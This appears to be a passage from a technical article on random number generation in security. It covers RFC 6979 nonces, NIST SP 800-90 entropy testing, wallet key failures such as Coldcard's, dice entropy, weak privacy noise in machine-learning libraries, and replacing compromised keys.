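RFC 6979, an informational document that Thomas Pornin published in the internet's RFC series in 2013, describes how to sign without a random number generator. The signer computes the nonce from the private key and the message:

1. Hash the message.
2. Use the private key and that hash to seed a CSPRNG built from HMAC, a keyed hash function.
3. Take a number from the CSPRNG as the nonce *k*. If it is zero or too large, take the next one.

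Different messages get unrelated nonces. Signing the same message again repeats the whole signature along with the nonce, so an attacker has no second equation to solve. The method is also easy to test because the RFC lists sample keys and messages with the correct nonces, whereas a random nonce has no correct value to compare with.

The private key still needs to come from a good generator. RFC 6979 would not have protected Coldcard owners, because the thieves could guess the seed from which the wallet derived its keys.

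Deterministic nonces also make some hardware attacks easier. In the earlier toy example, the private key is 37 and the nonce is 10, and a message with hash 15 gives the signature value 25. Suppose an attacker requests a second signature on the same message and disturbs the chip after it has chosen the nonce, so that it signs the hash 50 instead. The second signature value is 79. Both signatures use the same nonce, so an attacker who knows or can guess the altered hash can compute the key. RFC 6979 allows a variant that also mixes fresh random data into the nonce. This makes the attack harder, and even if the random data is predictable, the nonce stays secret because it still depends on the private key.

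### What the NIST standards assess

The SP 800-90 series divides a random number generator into parts. *Bridging the Gap Between Standards on Random Number Generation* (Barker, Kelsey and colleagues, 2026) describes how laboratories examine each part.

| Document | Subject | What the laboratory examines | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SP 800-90A | CSPRNG algorithms | Whether set inputs give the correct outputs | Revision 1 in force, revision 2 in preparation |
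| SP 800-90B | Entropy sources | Raw samples, data from restarts and the design | Final since January 2018 |
| SP 800-90C | How the parts fit together | The design and its documentation | Final since September 2025 |

NIST's *PRE-DRAFT Call for Comments* (2025) announced that the next version of SP 800-90A would add a generator based on SHAKE, a hash function whose output can be any length. NIST was still working on the revision in April 2026, according to ICMC's *NIST Update on SP 800-90A (DRBGs) (N21b)* (2026).

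The entropy source is the hardest part to assess. NIST's *Recommendation for the Entropy Sources Used for Random Bit Generation* (SP 800-90B) requires at least a million raw samples. The developer must also restart the source 1,000 times and collect 1,000 samples after each restart. The restart data can expose a source that looks random over a long run but begins almost the same way each time.

The laboratory starts from the lowest of several entropy estimates, including the developer's own. But statistics can only sanity-check an estimate, according to the 2026 comparison. A trustworthy estimate requires understanding the physical process that produces the noise.

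Once the device is in use, health tests watch for failures. One of them, the repetition count test, raises an alarm when a value appears too many times in a row. If each sample has *H* bits of min-entropy and the developer accepts a false-alarm probability of α, the limit is

*C* = 1 + ⌈−log₂ α / *H*⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 2 bits per sample and α = 2^−20, the alarm sounds at the 11th identical value.

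This test detects a stuck source but is slow to detect a partial failure. NIST gives the example of a source with 8 bits of entropy per sample and a limit of six repetitions. If the entropy fell to 4 bits, so that each sample had a 1 in 16 chance of matching the one before, the test would need about a million samples to detect the loss. A second test counts how often one value appears within a fixed window, which can reveal less obvious losses. *The SP 800-90B Approved Health Tests and Their Cutoffs* (Hill, 2024) found that the standard limits, which developers are free to replace with better ones, leave both tests with little power to detect failures in most designs.

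Health tests have to examine the raw noise, because hashing would hide a failure. They can't show which program uses the generator's output. The Coldcard's hardware generator was sound and could have passed every health test while the wallet code took its numbers from somewhere else.

### Testing what the application uses

A tester can check whether a program's keys depend on its entropy source by replacing the source with one that returns chosen values. If everything else stays the same, the program should make the same key whenever the source returns the same bytes, and a different key when the bytes change. If the bytes change and the key doesn't, the bytes never reached the key.

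The tester has to make the replacement in the right place. Coldcard's wallet code called a function named `random.bytes`, and a test that replaced this function would have passed because the wallet did use its output. Replacing the hardware generator's readings instead would have made the test fail, because those readings had no effect on the wallet seed.

Changing the input also doesn't reveal how much of it the program keeps. On the later Coldcards, the firmware hashed 40 bytes and kept only four bytes of the result, but changing any input bit would almost always have changed those four bytes. A tester could have detected the loss by trying many inputs with the rest of the generator's state fixed. With 2^32 possible results, 200,000 different inputs would be expected to produce about five repeats, whereas with 2^128 there would almost certainly be none.

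Testers can check finished devices without any special access by comparing the keys generated on many first boots. If about 720,000 keys are equally likely, a thousand boots have an even chance of producing a repeated key. A test of that size would probably have exposed a fault as large as Debian's, which left 294,912 possible keys. With 2^40 equally likely keys, testers would need about 1.2 million boots for the same even chance.

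An emulator can make the test much more sensitive. The tester starts each run with the same clock reading, serial number and process number, so only the entropy source can vary. If the keys repeat, entropy isn't reaching them. Milk Sad showed this with just two runs and a frozen clock.

Developers can also check the finished build using a map from the linker, which shows which file supplied each function. A script can stop the release unless the random function came from the hardware code. The script should also confirm that the weak generator is absent, since the hardware code may be present but never called. Any check on a setting has to test its value, whereas the one in Coldcard's build only tested whether the setting existed.

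Trezor checks every new wallet from outside the device. The device first commits to a random number, so it can't change it later. The owner's computer then supplies another, and Trezor's software verifies that the wallet used both. If a rigged device received the computer's number first, it could choose its own number to control the result. For example, if the two numbers were combined with XOR and the computer supplied 11, the device could supply 6 to produce 13.

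The check can't show that the device's number was unpredictable, because a device with a weak generator could commit to a guessable number and still pass. The wallet's security would then depend entirely on the computer's contribution, which is enough only if an attacker never learns it.

### Dice and other added sources

Dice let users supply entropy that doesn't depend on the device's electronics. Each roll of a fair die gives log₂ 6 (about 2.585) bits, so 50 rolls give about 129 bits and 99 give about 256.

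A biased die gives less entropy than a fair one. The last column of the table assumes that one face comes up a quarter of the time, which reduces the min-entropy to 2 bits per roll.

| Rolls | Fair die | Biased die |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.8 bits | 20 bits |
| 50 | 129.2 bits | 100 bits |
| 64 | 165.4 bits | 128 bits |
| 99 | 255.9 bits | 198 bits |

Ten rolls of a six-sided die allow only about 60 million results. Hashing a result gives a 256-bit number, but someone who can test a trillion phrases in 30 hours could try all 60 million possibilities in under seven seconds. Trezor notes that Coldcard used to warn about too few rolls and then proceed anyway, and that some users had lost money by rolling too few times years before 2026.

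The order of the rolls matters too. If someone throws 50 dice at once and types in the results sorted from ones to sixes, there are only about 3.5 million possible entries, which gives at most 22 bits of entropy instead of 129.

Mixing dice rolls with the device's own numbers is safer than relying on either alone. If two values are independent, their XOR is at least as hard to guess as the stronger one. A good hash of both values works almost as well, up to the length of its output. This is why Coldcard owners who had added enough rolls were safe.

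Mixing sources of randomness fails if they aren't independent. For example, XORing a number with a copy of itself always gives zero. Mixing also fails if the program discards most of the result or never uses it, however many sources there are.

A generator also has to add enough entropy at once. Suppose an attacker knows a generator's state, and the generator mixes in 32 unpredictable bits, produces some output, then mixes in another 32. The attacker can use the first output to find the first 32 bits, then search for the second 32 separately, which takes at most 2^33 guesses altogether. If the generator had mixed in all 64 bits together, the attacker would have had 2^64 candidates to try. SP 800-90C therefore requires a reseed to supply at least as many bits of entropy as the generator's security strength.

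SP 800-90C lets designers count entropy from dedicated hardware alone, which is more cautious, or also from sources such as mouse movements. If the hardware supplies 100 bits of entropy and the mouse 60, a request for 128 bits succeeds only under the second method. A designer who uses the first method can still mix in the mouse movements as a precaution.

### Noise in machine-learning libraries

Machine-learning programs use random numbers to shuffle data and set a model's starting values. They usually need speed and repeatable results more than secrecy, so a fast statistical PRNG often suits them. Such a PRNG is a poor choice for differential privacy, which protects the people in a dataset by adding random noise.

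A procedure *M* is differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one record and any set of results *S*,

P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ e^ε · P(*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*) + δ.

With small values of ε and δ, the result reveals little about any one person, provided that nobody can predict the noise. If a hospital publishes a patient count of 43 and an attacker works out that the noise was +3, they know the true count was 40.

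Prabhu and colleagues surveyed 13 machine-learning frameworks and libraries and found only two that offered cryptographically secure noise, Opacus and Diffprivlib. Opacus uses an insecure generator by default because it is faster, and its developers advise users to switch to the secure generator for final training. But the secure one depends on a library that nobody has updated since 2021 and doesn't work with current versions without extra effort.

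TensorFlow Federated trains one model on data held by many participants. According to Prabhu and colleagues, the software seeds its privacy noise from the server's clock and increases the seed predictably each round. A participant who knows the start time to within ten seconds has about ten million possible seeds to try, one for each microsecond, which is about 23 bits. After finding the seed, they could subtract the noise and try to reconstruct other participants' data. The researchers describe this attack but don't report carrying it out.

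Auditing tools for differential privacy don't detect insecure random number generators. The researchers ran one of these tools, DeltaSiege, on Opacus ten times at each of six privacy settings. When protection against a separate rounding flaw was on, DeltaSiege reported violations in 36 of 60 runs with the secure generator and 32 of 60 with the insecure one. Without that protection, the counts were 59 and 60. The tool examines how the noise is distributed, and both generators give nearly the same distribution.

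Predictable noise is less of a concern for randomised smoothing, which adds noise to a model's input and tests whether its answer stays the same. The result can certify that no small change to the input would alter the answer. Prabhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which an attacker obtained false certificates by replacing NumPy's generator with a malicious one. A secure generator helps only if the attacker can't replace it.

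The researchers built RNGGuard, a tool that replaces unsafe random calls while a program runs. In a test of private training on a small image model, enforcing safe calls added 16.5% to the running time. Adding statistical tests on a tenth of the random sequences raised the time for one pass through the data from 55 to 108 seconds. These tests can detect noise with the wrong distribution, but a predictable generator can pass them.

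### Replacing secrets that already exist

Updating a weak generator changes only the numbers it produces afterwards. If an old key was one of 2^32 possibilities, an attacker can still find it. Mixing new entropy into the key doesn't strengthen it, because the result is a different key. For a wallet, the new key has a different address, and the old key still controls the money at the old address.

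The owner has to fix the generator, then make a new secret and make sure nothing still accepts the old one. A website has to cancel its old session tokens, and a server's administrator has to remove the old public key from every machine that trusts it. Many administrators never did this after the Debian flaw. Changing the password on an encrypted disk may not be enough, because the password often protects a separate disk key that stays the same. In that case, the owner has to re-encrypt the data with a new disk key.

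A new key can't protect information that an attacker has already copied. An attacker who saved encrypted files can decrypt them after finding the old key, and one who saved a result with predictable noise can remove the noise later.
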